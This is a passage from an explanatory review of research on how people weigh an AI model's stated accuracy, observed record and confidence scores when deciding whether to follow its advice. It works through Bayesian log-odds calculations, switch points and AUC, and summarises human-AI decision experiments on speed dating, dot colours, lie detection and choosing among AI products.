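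Direct comparisons also find many similarities. Colombatto and Fleming's participants judged both a person and a robot to be more confident after quick choices than slow ones, and after correct choices than wrong ones. Speed affected their judgments of the robot somewhat more, while task difficulty affected their judgments of the person somewhat more. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between trust in people and trust in equally capable artificial agents, either in participants' behaviour or in the trust they reported. The evidence for no difference was strong for behaviour but ambiguous for reported trust, which varied widely between studies. Research on aversion and appreciation suggests that the average difference is near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

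A habit can also carry over to judgments of models but be stronger or weaker there. People learn from the mistakes of both humans and machines, but if Dietvorst and colleagues are right, they learn more from a machine's. People might then give a model's stated accuracy less than the 0.23 weight they gave a written description of a gamble, because seeing a few errors would reduce their reliance on it more.

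The kind of experience also matters. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw each forecast beside the true result. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people wrote plans for events such as a camping trip, and the researchers gave about half of them, chosen at random, advice from a language model.

Getting the advice raised people's confidence in the system, even though they had no correct answers to compare it with. Those who relied on the advice often missed key information. A clerk who never learns how claims turn out may likewise grow more confident in a model just by using it.

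### The same signals under two labels

The older research therefore supplies hypotheses about how people judge models, and some look more likely to hold than others. An experiment to test which ones transfer would have to tell half the participants that the source is a person and the other half that it is a model, while showing both groups the same stated accuracy, record of right and wrong answers, and confidence scores. It would also have to vary each of these signals in the same way for both groups.

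*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) came closest. Participants answered 32 questions of one type by moving a slider between two options, so its position also showed how sure they were. They then saw advice on the same slider and could adjust their answer. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI. They told both groups that the source was 80% accurate.

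| Task | Moved their answer, human label | Moved their answer, AI label | Source they expected to do better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Recognising a city | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Guessing a person's income level | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Humans |

The label changed how often people used the advice, and they mostly used it more when it was attributed to the source they thought was better at the task. When people did change their answers, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels in the size of the change. In a smaller experiment, 37 dermatologists received a real model's advice on skin lesions, and the label made almost no difference to how often they changed their answers (29.7% when the advice was labelled as AI and 29.8% when it was labelled as human).

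The study also bears on a prediction from the research on panels, that a confidence score should influence people more when stated accuracy is higher. In the painting task, Vodrahalli and colleagues told further groups that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate. More confident advice made people more likely to move their answer in the 65% and 80% groups, but the effect was smallest, and not significant, in the 95% group. If anything, this is the reverse of the prediction, perhaps because people who believe a source is nearly always right see little need to check how sure it is. The researchers report no test of whether the effect differed between groups, so the evidence is only suggestive.

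Participants in the study never learned whether the advice was right, so they could not weigh observed accuracy. The researchers also do not report whether confident advice had a different effect under the two labels, which matters more than whether people favour one label overall. If raising a confidence score from 0.60 to 0.85 made people switch 10 percentage points more often under either label, what psychologists know about confident advisers would carry over to models, even if people followed the model less in general. It would not carry over if the increase were 10 points for a person and 2 for a model.

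Such a difference between two differences is hard to measure because, with equal groups, its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison between the labels. An experiment therefore needs about four times as many participants to detect an effect of the same size. The condition that most justifies the larger sample is a high score after a poor record, because that is where the older findings conflict most about what people will do.

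## How accuracy and confidence should be combined, and an experiment that tested it

The older research gives conflicting predictions about how people will respond to a high confidence score from a model with a poor accuracy record. How they should respond is easier to work out, and most of it requires only counting.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 claims and shows either high or low confidence for each. It shows high confidence for 60 of the 80 claims it gets right and for 5 of the 20 it gets wrong.

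| Confidence | Model right | Model wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Low | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| All claims | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A clerk who is right 65% of the time on every kind of claim should follow the model's high-confidence predictions, which are right 92% of the time, and ignore its low-confidence ones, which are right 57% of the time. Out of 100 claims, the clerk would then get about 60 of the 65 high-confidence claims and about 23 of the 35 low-confidence claims right, for an accuracy of about 83%. Always following the model would give 80%, and never following it would give 65%.

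The clerk needed only the last column of the table for this, but that column depends on the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the model gets only 50 of the next 100 claims right, but still gives "high" to three quarters of its right predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones. Now "high" covers 37.5 right predictions and 12.5 wrong ones on average, so high predictions are right 75% of the time and low ones 25%. The clerk should still follow the high predictions. A colleague who is right on 80% of claims should have followed the high predictions before, but should now ignore the model completely.

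### The log-odds rule

What stayed the same in both cases is that "high" was three times as common among right predictions as among wrong ones (75% against 25%). This is the score's *likelihood ratio*. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that a prediction is right. Multiplying by 3 gives 12 to 1, or 92%. An accuracy of 50% means even odds, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

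log-odds that this prediction is correct = log-odds of overall accuracy + log of the score's likelihood ratio

For a high score from the 80% model, the sum is 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485, the natural logarithm of 12. The rule is Bayes' theorem applied to whether the model is right.

Real models show why both terms matter. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models" on 1,273 questions. These models choose among fixed options and give each option a probability. Kev 4B answered 68% of the questions correctly, and JEV answered 88% correctly. An answer counts as "high" here if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.90.

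| | Kev 4B | JEV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds from overall accuracy | 2.1 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Share of right answers marked high | 22% | 77% |
| Share of wrong answers marked high | 1.5% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of "high" | 15 | 8 |
| Share of high answers that were right | 97.0% | 98.3% |

A high score from Kev 4B was stronger evidence that an answer was right than a high score from JEV. But JEV's high-scoring answers were right slightly more often, because JEV had better odds of being right to begin with. Kev 4B made only six errors among its high-scoring answers, so its ratio of 15 is a rough estimate.

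The likelihood ratio has to come from each model's own results, because two models can be equally confident but differ in accuracy. JEV's high answers had an average probability of 0.982 and were right 98.3% of the time. A third model, Solar Decide, had nearly the same average probability for its high answers, 0.979, but they were right only 89.2% of the time.

### Counting the accuracy twice

A calibrated score already takes the model's overall accuracy into account. Suppose the model in the first example showed 0.92 and 0.57 instead of "high" and "low". Both scores start from the model's 80% accuracy, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives a probability of 0.92, and dividing them by 3 gives 0.57. A clerk who reads 0.92 and then becomes more confident because the model is known to be 80% accurate has counted the accuracy twice.

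This does little harm for the high predictions, because the clerk would have followed them anyway. Their odds rise from 12:1 to 48:1, or 98%. But it raises the low predictions from 57% to 84%, so a clerk who is right 65% of the time would accept all of them and end up with 80% accuracy, the same as someone who never looked at the scores.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) makes a similar point about classifiers in general. A classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in the training data, so they can be wrong where those frequencies differ. In speaker verification, where a system checks whether a voice belongs to a given person, developers often don't know the right starting odds when they train the system, so they usually train it to output only the likelihood ratio, which is combined with the starting odds later.

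If a model gives only a calibrated probability that its prediction is correct, a user can still adjust it when the model's accuracy changes. The user converts the probability to odds, divides by the old overall odds of a correct prediction, and multiplies by the new ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this adjustment for changes in how common a condition is, and the same algebra applies when the outcome is whether a prediction is correct.

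The clerk's model has a stated accuracy of 90% and gave the claim a score of 0.85. The score means odds of 5.7 to 1, and the stated accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.63. The score is lower than usual for this model, so it is mild evidence against the prediction. If the model's true accuracy on the clerk's claims is 55%, the chance that this prediction is right is 43%. If the true accuracy is 75%, the chance is 65%. Which accuracy to use depends on how to weigh a short record against a test result, but both answers are well below 77%, the average of the clerk's three numbers.

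The adjustment assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old accuracy and that right and wrong predictions still get the same mix of scores as before, which may not be true. Suppose the new claims are harder and the model therefore gives "high" to only 20 of 100 claims and "low" to the other 80, with each level as reliable as before. Accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, but "high" predictions are still right 92% of the time. A clerk who lowered the scores would be correcting for a drop in accuracy that the scores already reflect.

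The clerk can get some idea of which case applies by counting the scores before learning any outcomes. If right and wrong predictions had each kept their old mix of scores, an accuracy of 64% would have produced about 57 high scores in 100, not 20.

### The switch point

Most models give a score anywhere between 0 and 1 instead of two levels. Li and Steyvers extended the calculation to such scores in *Beyond Accuracy*. They assume that the log-odds of the scores follow one bell curve for right predictions, centred on μ₁, and another for wrong ones, centred on μ₀, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. Writing logit(*c*) for the log-odds of a score *c*, the log of its likelihood ratio is then a straight line:

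(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² × [logit(*c*) − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2]

A user who is right with probability *h* should follow the model whenever its prediction is more likely than that to be right. The score at which the two chances are equal is the *switch point*, *c*\*. With θ for the model's accuracy, the log-odds rule gives:

logit(*c*\*) = σ²[logit(*h*) − logit(θ)]/(μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

Suppose a model's confidence scores centre on 0.73 when it is right and 0.27 when it is wrong (μ₁ = 1, μ₀ = −1, σ = 1). If the model is 66% accurate, a user who is right 55% of the time should follow it whenever its score is above 0.44. If the model's accuracy fell to 40%, the user should follow it only when its score is above 0.58.

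If the scores are calibrated, the formula reduces to *c*\* = *h*. The user then follows the model when its score is higher than their own chance of being right, and doesn't need to know the model's accuracy.

Some people use a rule of this kind. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), 90 participants mentioned using an AI's confidence scores, and 27% of them described an explicit threshold below which they were likely to distrust the AI. A threshold works best if the model gives the same case the same score each time, which not every model does. When Freyer and colleagues ran JEV three times, its score for the chosen answer stayed exactly the same on only 45% of questions, though the average change between two runs was about 0.014.

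### AUC and combined accuracy

How much a user gains from the switch point depends on how far apart the two bell curves are. Li and Steyvers measure this distance as *d* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ and convert it to the AUC, which compares the scores of right and wrong predictions in pairs.

In the example with two levels, the 80 right and 20 wrong predictions form 1,600 pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in 900 of them (60 × 15) and the lower score in 100 (20 × 5). The other 600 are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 1,200/1,600, or 0.75. It is still 0.75 when accuracy falls to 50%, because it doesn't depend on how many predictions of each kind there are.

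This differs from the AUC in most medical research, which measures how well a test separates patients with a condition from those without it. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) calls the version used here "correctness AUROC" to avoid confusion.

For bell curves, the AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Li and Steyvers then derive the accuracy of a user who always switches at the right point:

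combined accuracy = θ[1 − Φ(*r*)] + *h*[θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)]

where *r* = [logit(*h*) − logit(θ)]/*d* − *d*/2

Here Φ(*r*) is the share of the model's right predictions that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong ones that do. The first term counts the right predictions the user accepts. The second counts the cases the user gets right alone after rejecting the model's prediction, which are assumed to be a share *h* of all rejected cases.

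Suppose a user who is right 55% of the time works with a model that is 66% accurate and has an AUC of 0.76. The user rejects 17% of the model's right predictions and 51% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, the user accepts about 55 right predictions and rejects about 29 predictions in total. The user then decides those 29 cases and gets about 16 right, so the combined accuracy is about 71%.

If the model is replaced with one that is only 55% accurate but has an AUC of 0.99, the user rejects just 5% of its right predictions and 95% of its wrong ones. The user accepts about 52 right predictions and decides about 45 cases alone, getting 25 of them right, so combined accuracy is about 77%. That is six points higher than with the first model, even though this model is 11 points less accurate. Li and Steyvers call this an *inversion*.

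An inversion can happen only if the user can do something useful with the cases the model is unsure of. Someone guessing among four options is right 25% of the time and would reach 66% with the first model and 64% with the second. When a model is nearly always right, its confidence scores matter little even to a better user. If the model is 95% accurate and has an AUC of 0.80, the formula predicts that a user who is right 55% of the time would reach almost exactly 95% with it, because there is hardly ever a good reason to overrule the model.

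Calibration doesn't appear in the formula because the user is supposed to know what each score really means and correct for any bias. In the rheumatology study, for example, the scores of one model, Microsoft-Decision-1, were far too high, with an average gap of 33 points between confidence and accuracy. Its AUC was still 0.811, and an ideal user would lose nothing from its overconfidence.

### The experiment with five assistants

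To test these predictions, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people in the United States. On each of 100 trials, participants watched 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of three others move down the screen for three seconds, then picked the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its confidence score and could revise their own answer and rating before learning the correct colour.

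The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five assistants. The last column below shows the formula's result for a user who starts at 55%, the average for all participants.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | First answers right | Final answers right | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
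| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Among the four assistants with the same accuracy, a higher AUC led to significantly better final answers. It also made participants' final accuracy more likely to exceed both their own initial accuracy and the assistant's. Raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.99 increased the margin over the higher of those two accuracies by about 10 points.

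Li and Steyvers also found the inversion, in which participants did better with a less accurate assistant. They compared the 55%-accurate assistant with the three 66%-accurate ones that had lower AUCs. The odds of a correct final answer with those three were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with the 55%-accurate assistant, and all three differences were significant. These ratios adjust for whether the participant's first answer was right. The unadjusted ratios, calculated from the percentages in the table, are closer to 1, at 0.57, 0.63 and 0.76.

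The comparison with the 0.89 assistant is the weakest of the three, because participants with the 55%-accurate assistant happened to start four points higher and the two groups gained about the same amount (21 and 20 points). But this head start should explain little of the five-point difference in final accuracy. An ideal user of the 0.89 assistant keeps their own answer on only about a third of trials, so four more points of skill would add just over one point to their final accuracy.

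With only 21 to 23 people per assistant, smaller effects are hard to detect. The two assistants with an AUC of 0.99 both led to 78%, while the formula predicts a difference of about five points. A rough 95% interval for the observed difference extends about five points either way, which is too wide to show whether the formula is right or accuracy stops mattering once the scores are good enough.

### Whether people found the switch point

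Final accuracy came within about four points of the formula's prediction for every assistant, but this is weak evidence that participants reasoned as the formula assumes, because a badly placed switch point often lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose a user who is right 55% of the time believes they are right 70% of the time, and so too often overrules the assistant with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76. Their final accuracy would be 69% instead of 71%. Participants with this assistant also achieved 69%, but the experiment could not reliably detect a difference this small.

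*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found this kind of overconfidence. People responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the accuracy users lose into two parts: the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. In the first example, a clerk who always follows the model relies on it too much and loses about three points. A clerk who follows it on 65 claims picked at random relies on it the right amount but in the wrong cases, and loses eight points, ending at 75%. Li and Steyvers report accuracy before and after advice but not how often participants switched, so their results don't separate the two kinds of loss.

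Participants weren't told how accurate their assistant was, so they had to learn both its accuracy and the meaning of its scores from the feedback. The final accuracy includes the early trials, when they knew little about either. This may explain part of the shortfall with the best assistant (78% against 82%), since Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that people get better at reading scores with practice. Because participants weren't told the assistant's accuracy, the experiment shows the value of sensitive scores but not how people combine them with a stated accuracy.

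People may also respond to a confidence score that they should mostly ignore. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The advice came with high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 points. On seven, this pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

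Fregosi and colleagues call the first group "calibrated", in the same loose sense as the witness studies, but participants could not tell which group a puzzle belonged to. The confidence labels matched the AI's correctness on eight puzzles and failed to match it on seven, so they were a poor guide to whether the AI was right. Participants were still more likely to accept its advice when the label showed high confidence.

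### How sensitive real models are

The dot experiment's best assistants had an AUC of 0.99, and tests of real models have mostly found much lower values. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 language models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Their AUCs ranged from 0.498, about chance, to 0.806. The 13 decision models that Freyer and colleagues tested did better, at 0.766 to 0.901. In a small benchmark of 135 medical trials, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUC of 0.919 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

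Inversions are possible in this range, but they are smaller. For a user who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives 80% with an 80%-accurate model whose AUC is 0.70, and 81% with a 75%-accurate model whose AUC is 0.90. The large increase in AUC slightly more than offsets the five-point drop in accuracy.

The AUC also becomes harder to measure as models improve, because calculating it requires wrong answers to compare with right ones. The newer GPT-5.5 made no errors in the same 135 trials, so it had no AUC. The rheumatology study doesn't report an AUC for any model with fewer than five errors.

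An overall AUC, like an overall accuracy, can hide differences between kinds of question. Cacioli found that the AUC of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485 on natural science. Estimates for single subjects were unreliable for most models, but this gap was too large to be explained by chance. A user who learned what Gemini's scores meant from a mixture of questions would rely on them far too much in natural science.

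### Users and models that fail on the same cases

Both the counting example and the formula assume that the user is equally accurate on every case. Suppose the clerk's 65% breaks down into 76% on claims with high scores and 45% on claims with low scores, because claims that are hard for the model are also hard for people. If the clerk follows only the high-score predictions, 60 of those answers are correct and the clerk gets about 16 of the remaining claims right, for a total of 76%. Always following the model is better, at 80%. To decide whether to follow the low-score predictions, the clerk should compare the model's 57% accuracy on those claims with their own accuracy on the same claims, which few people know.

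The dot task nearly guaranteed that the assumption was true. Every trial had the same numbers of dots, so few trials were much harder than others. Photographs vary more in difficulty. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers made 4,000 pairings of people's labels for distorted photographs with those of 20 image classifiers. A computer chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given how confident the person and the classifier were. Li and Steyvers used a version of the formula that lets the user's confidence vary from case to case.

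The accuracy the formula predicted correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy the pairs achieved. But the classifier's AUC had only about half the predicted effect (a coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.15), probably because heavy distortion made people and classifiers fail on the same photographs. When a classifier's score was low, the person often couldn't help either.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested what happens when a user's own judgment is systematically off relative to the score. In their study, 703 participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

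For one group, the researchers chose the visible cards to make a pile look redder than it was when it had fewer reds than the AI's confidence implied, and less red than it was when it had more. So among piles with the same AI confidence, participants tended to feel surest of red when red was least likely. Two other groups saw the same AI without this distortion.

When their first guess was the worse bet, participants in the other two groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often. The researchers then adjusted the AI's confidence to account for how participants' own confidence related to the outcomes, which improved the distorted group's results by about two points. So even a perfectly calibrated score can be less useful to some users than to others, depending on what they already believe.

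The log-odds rule can include the user's own evidence, but only the part that the model's score doesn't already reflect. A radiologist and a model that look at the same scan share most of their evidence, and adding their log-odds as if they were independent counts it twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues) found that radiologists make this mistake. They also give the AI's predictions too little weight, which pushes their estimates the other way, but the two errors need not cancel out on any particular scan. The researchers conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

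## Stated accuracy and the record a user sees

The calculations so far assumed that the user knows how accurate the model is. In practice, the accuracy a user observes may differ from the stated accuracy, and the user has to decide how much to revise their belief in the stated figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the founding experiments on how people do this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*.

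### Predicting speed dates

In the first experiment, 1,994 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, read profiles of people who had been on 40 real speed dates, one person per date. Each profile gave the person's age and field of study, how much the person valued qualities such as sincerity and intelligence, and how the person had rated their date on those qualities. Participants predicted whether this person would want to see their date again, then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

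The instructions gave the model's accuracy on a large data set as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. Participants who got a figure saw it again beside every prediction. All four figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that had those accuracies on 500 test cases but made identical predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment. Participants therefore all saw the same predictions, and only the stated accuracy differed.

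Participants saw no results during the first 20 dates. A feedback screen then showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%, before they went on to the other 20. At the end, they rated how much they had trusted the model in each half.

The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained, a measure known as η².

| Measure | Before the feedback screen | After it |
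| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Stated accuracy significantly affected all three measures in both halves, but the effect was much smaller once participants had seen the model's record. The trust ratings are the weakest evidence, because participants rated their trust for both halves at the end and had to remember how they felt before the feedback.

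In the first half, participants followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60% or 70%. Participants who were given no accuracy figure behaved much like the 60% and 70% groups. In the second half, the 70% group no longer differed significantly from the 90% and 95% groups, and most of the remaining differences were between those two groups and the 60% group.

Half the participants earned a flat $1.50, and the others also earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. The bonus had no significant effect on any measure in either half of the experiment. Since it could more than triple their pay, carelessness probably doesn't explain the results, but how people respond to a few dollars is a poor guide to what a doctor would do with a patient's life at stake.

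### Records of 55% and 100%

A record of 80% isn't far from most of the stated figures. In a second experiment, with 757 new participants, Yin and colleagues stated an accuracy of 60% or 90% and used sets of dates on which the model was right 55% or 100% of the time.

Before the feedback, the 90% group followed the model more often than the other group in both versions. The 90% group still did so after a record of 100%, but after a record of 55%, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they followed the model or how much they trusted it.

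The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, varied both the model's stated accuracy (50% or 90%) and the share of the first 20 dates it predicted correctly (55%, 80% or 100%). Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates. A better record made participants follow the model more, whichever stated accuracy they had read at the start.

In the third experiment, however, stated accuracy mattered even after a record of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough to have a detectable effect, while the gap between 60% and 90% was not. The model's predictions in the second half may also have played a part. They were right 80% of the time in the third experiment but only 55% of the time in the second, where some may have looked odd enough to discredit the model.

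### How much 20 cases should count

The insurance clerk's model also has a stated accuracy of 90% and a record of 55%, or 11 of 20. Suppose the 90% comes from 500 test cases. Pooling the two case for case gives 450 + 11 correct predictions out of 520, or 89%, so the clerk's own record barely changes the estimate. This is reasonable only if the test cases resemble the clerk's claims. If the clerk doubts the test data enough to count it as only 20 cases, the estimate is 18 + 11 out of 40, or 72.5%.

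Both estimates use a weight for the test data that was set before seeing the record, but the record should also affect that weight. A model that was truly 90% accurate on such claims would almost never do this badly, so the poor record is evidence that the stated figure doesn't apply.

Suppose the clerk starts out 90% sure that the stated figure applies to these claims, and thinks that if it doesn't, any accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of exactly 11 correct predictions in 20 is about 0.00005 if the figure applies and 1 in 21 if it doesn't, so the record is about 900 times as likely if the figure doesn't apply. The clerk's starting odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the figure become about 100 to 1 against it, and the clerk's estimate of the model's accuracy on these claims falls to 55%. A clerk who had been 99% sure of the figure would still end up with an estimate of 58%.

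The same calculation works for other records and other stated figures:

| Stated accuracy | Estimate after 11 of 20 | Estimate after 16 of 20 | Estimate after 20 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 62% | 95% |
| 90% | 55% | 89% | 90% |

After 16 of 20, the stated figure should still make a large difference, because that record is fairly compatible with both 60% and 90%. After 11 or 20 of 20, it should make little difference, because one of the two stated figures has become hard to believe. (The slightly lower estimates for the 90% model in those columns come from the assumption that a stated figure applies either exactly or not at all.)

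Participants in the first experiment saw a record of 16 out of 20 and gave it far more weight than it has in the calculation. η² depends on the square of the differences between groups, so if participants within each group varied about as much in both halves, its drop from 6.1% to 1.4% means the differences in switch fraction shrank to slightly under half their original size. In the calculation, they shrink by only about a tenth. Twenty new cases would halve the influence of a test result only if the test were itself worth about 20 cases. The three measures in the first table imply that participants treated it as worth roughly 13 to 18.

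That is a rough estimate, since how often people switch may not rise in proportion to what they believe. Participants knew only that the test set was "large", not that it held 500 cases. Even so, they gave the stated figure a weight of 0.40 to 0.47, well above the weight of 0.23 that fitted how people used written odds in repeated gambles.

An accurate model can have an unlucky start, and Yin and colleagues warn that people could come to distrust it after a few bad predictions. If a model is right 90% of the time, about one user in eight will see it get 16 or fewer of their first 20 cases right.

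Results were mixed for the more extreme records. After people saw the model get 11 of 20 predictions right, its stated accuracy should have mattered little, and in the second experiment it had no significant effect. In the third it did, although the estimates for stated accuracies of 50% and 90% should have been only about five points apart. After 20 of 20, the 90% group still followed the model more than the 60% group, even though both should have thought it about equally good. Perhaps people abandon a high stated accuracy after a bad record more readily than a low one after a perfect record. Yin and colleagues could not test this directly because the dates differed between the two versions.

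### The user's own accuracy

In all ten groups of the first experiment, participants agreed with the model more often after the feedback. This includes the groups told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate, who had just learned that it was right only 80% of the time. If people had simply compared the record with the stated figure, these groups should have agreed with the model less often.

Yin and colleagues propose that people compare the model's record with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model in the first half, so nearly everyone had a reason to follow it more.

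People might instead compare their own accuracy with the model's stated accuracy. To separate the two explanations, Yin and colleagues looked at 176 participants who had beaten a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but not the observed 80%. If these participants were comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have followed the model less. But their average switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group. The rise was significant for those with a stated accuracy of 60% but not for those with 70%, a group of only 30.

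Participants' comparison of the model's record with their own did not fully explain how often they followed it. In the second experiment, some participants were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it get 55% right, and did worse than 55% themselves. By that comparison alone, they should have followed the model more after the feedback, but their switch fraction hardly changed. Seeing the model fall short of its stated accuracy may have cancelled out the effect of seeing it outperform them.

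All the participants got feedback, so some of the increase may just reflect getting used to the model. In the event-planning study by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, people grew more confident in a system even though they had no correct answers to check it against.

Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make some predictions before they use a model, so that they can see how accurate their predictions are. Otherwise people have to guess their own accuracy, and they often guess too high.

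### Disclosure in lie detection

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied people who did not know their own accuracy and, in half the groups, did not know the AI's either. Their 545 American participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. They earned a $3 bonus if their final answer on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

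The AI's guesses came from a system built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The system had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which five transcripts to show so that the AI was right on one, two or three of them. Before deciding whether to switch, half the participants were told how many of the five guesses were right, but none were told which ones. The disclosed accuracy was for the five transcripts they saw, so they had no reason to wonder whether it applied.

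| AI's accuracy | Participants' first guesses right | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final answers right, accuracy hidden | Final answers right, accuracy shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

The switch rates are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed, so they are lower than a switch fraction would be. When participants didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often for all three advisers. Disclosing the accuracy significantly reduced switching to the two weaker advisers but did not significantly affect switching to the best one.

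Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to what people assume when they have no figure. Participants in the hidden condition expected the AI to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever adviser they had. A disclosed 60% matched that expectation, while 20% and 40% fell below it. In the speed-dating experiment, too, people with no figure acted as if the model were about 60% or 70% accurate. Whether a disclosed figure raises or lowers reliance may therefore depend on what users would otherwise have assumed.

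The case for disclosing the 20% adviser's accuracy is weaker than the switch rates suggest. Participants who didn't know its accuracy ended five points below the accuracy of their first guesses, a significant drop, while those who did know showed no drop. But the first group happened to start at about 31% and the second at about 25%, so the second had less accuracy to lose by following an adviser that was right 20% of the time. Both groups ended at about the same accuracy.

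Participants missed out on more accuracy with the best AI adviser. Those who knew that it was right on three of the five transcripts could have reached 60% by accepting all its answers, but they reached only 46%. They switched to its answer on 23% of transcripts. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 65% of transcripts and would have accepted its answer in only about a third of those disagreements. Only 37% of their first guesses were right, but they were about 60% confident in them, and people who think they are as accurate as the AI have little reason to switch.

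Explaining a model's accuracy better won't help much if people misjudge their own ability. He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain what a stated accuracy means to people assessing loan applications. The analogies were not enough to produce appropriate reliance, in their view probably because users overestimated their own ability.

### Choosing among systems with a stated accuracy

In both experiments, people had one model and decided whether to follow it. Users may also have to choose among several products, some of which may be less accurate in use than advertised. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 330 participants in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*.

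Participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems before seeing its answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right, and a new set of ten systems appeared. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

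Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a label of about 90%, and so did a third of the bad ones. The other bad systems had a label of about 65%. Participants knew that a third of the bad systems had a high label.

Erlei and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to calculate the expected accuracy of a system with a high label, which depends heavily on how many sellers' stated figures are wrong. With six bad systems in the pool, four good systems and two bad ones have the high label, so a system with that label has a two-thirds chance of being good and an expected accuracy of 65%. For a stated accuracy of 90%, the expected accuracy is 81% with three bad systems in the pool and 34% with nine.

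| Bad systems in ten | Delegated to a bad one, no label | Delegated to a bad one, with label | Random choice among high labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

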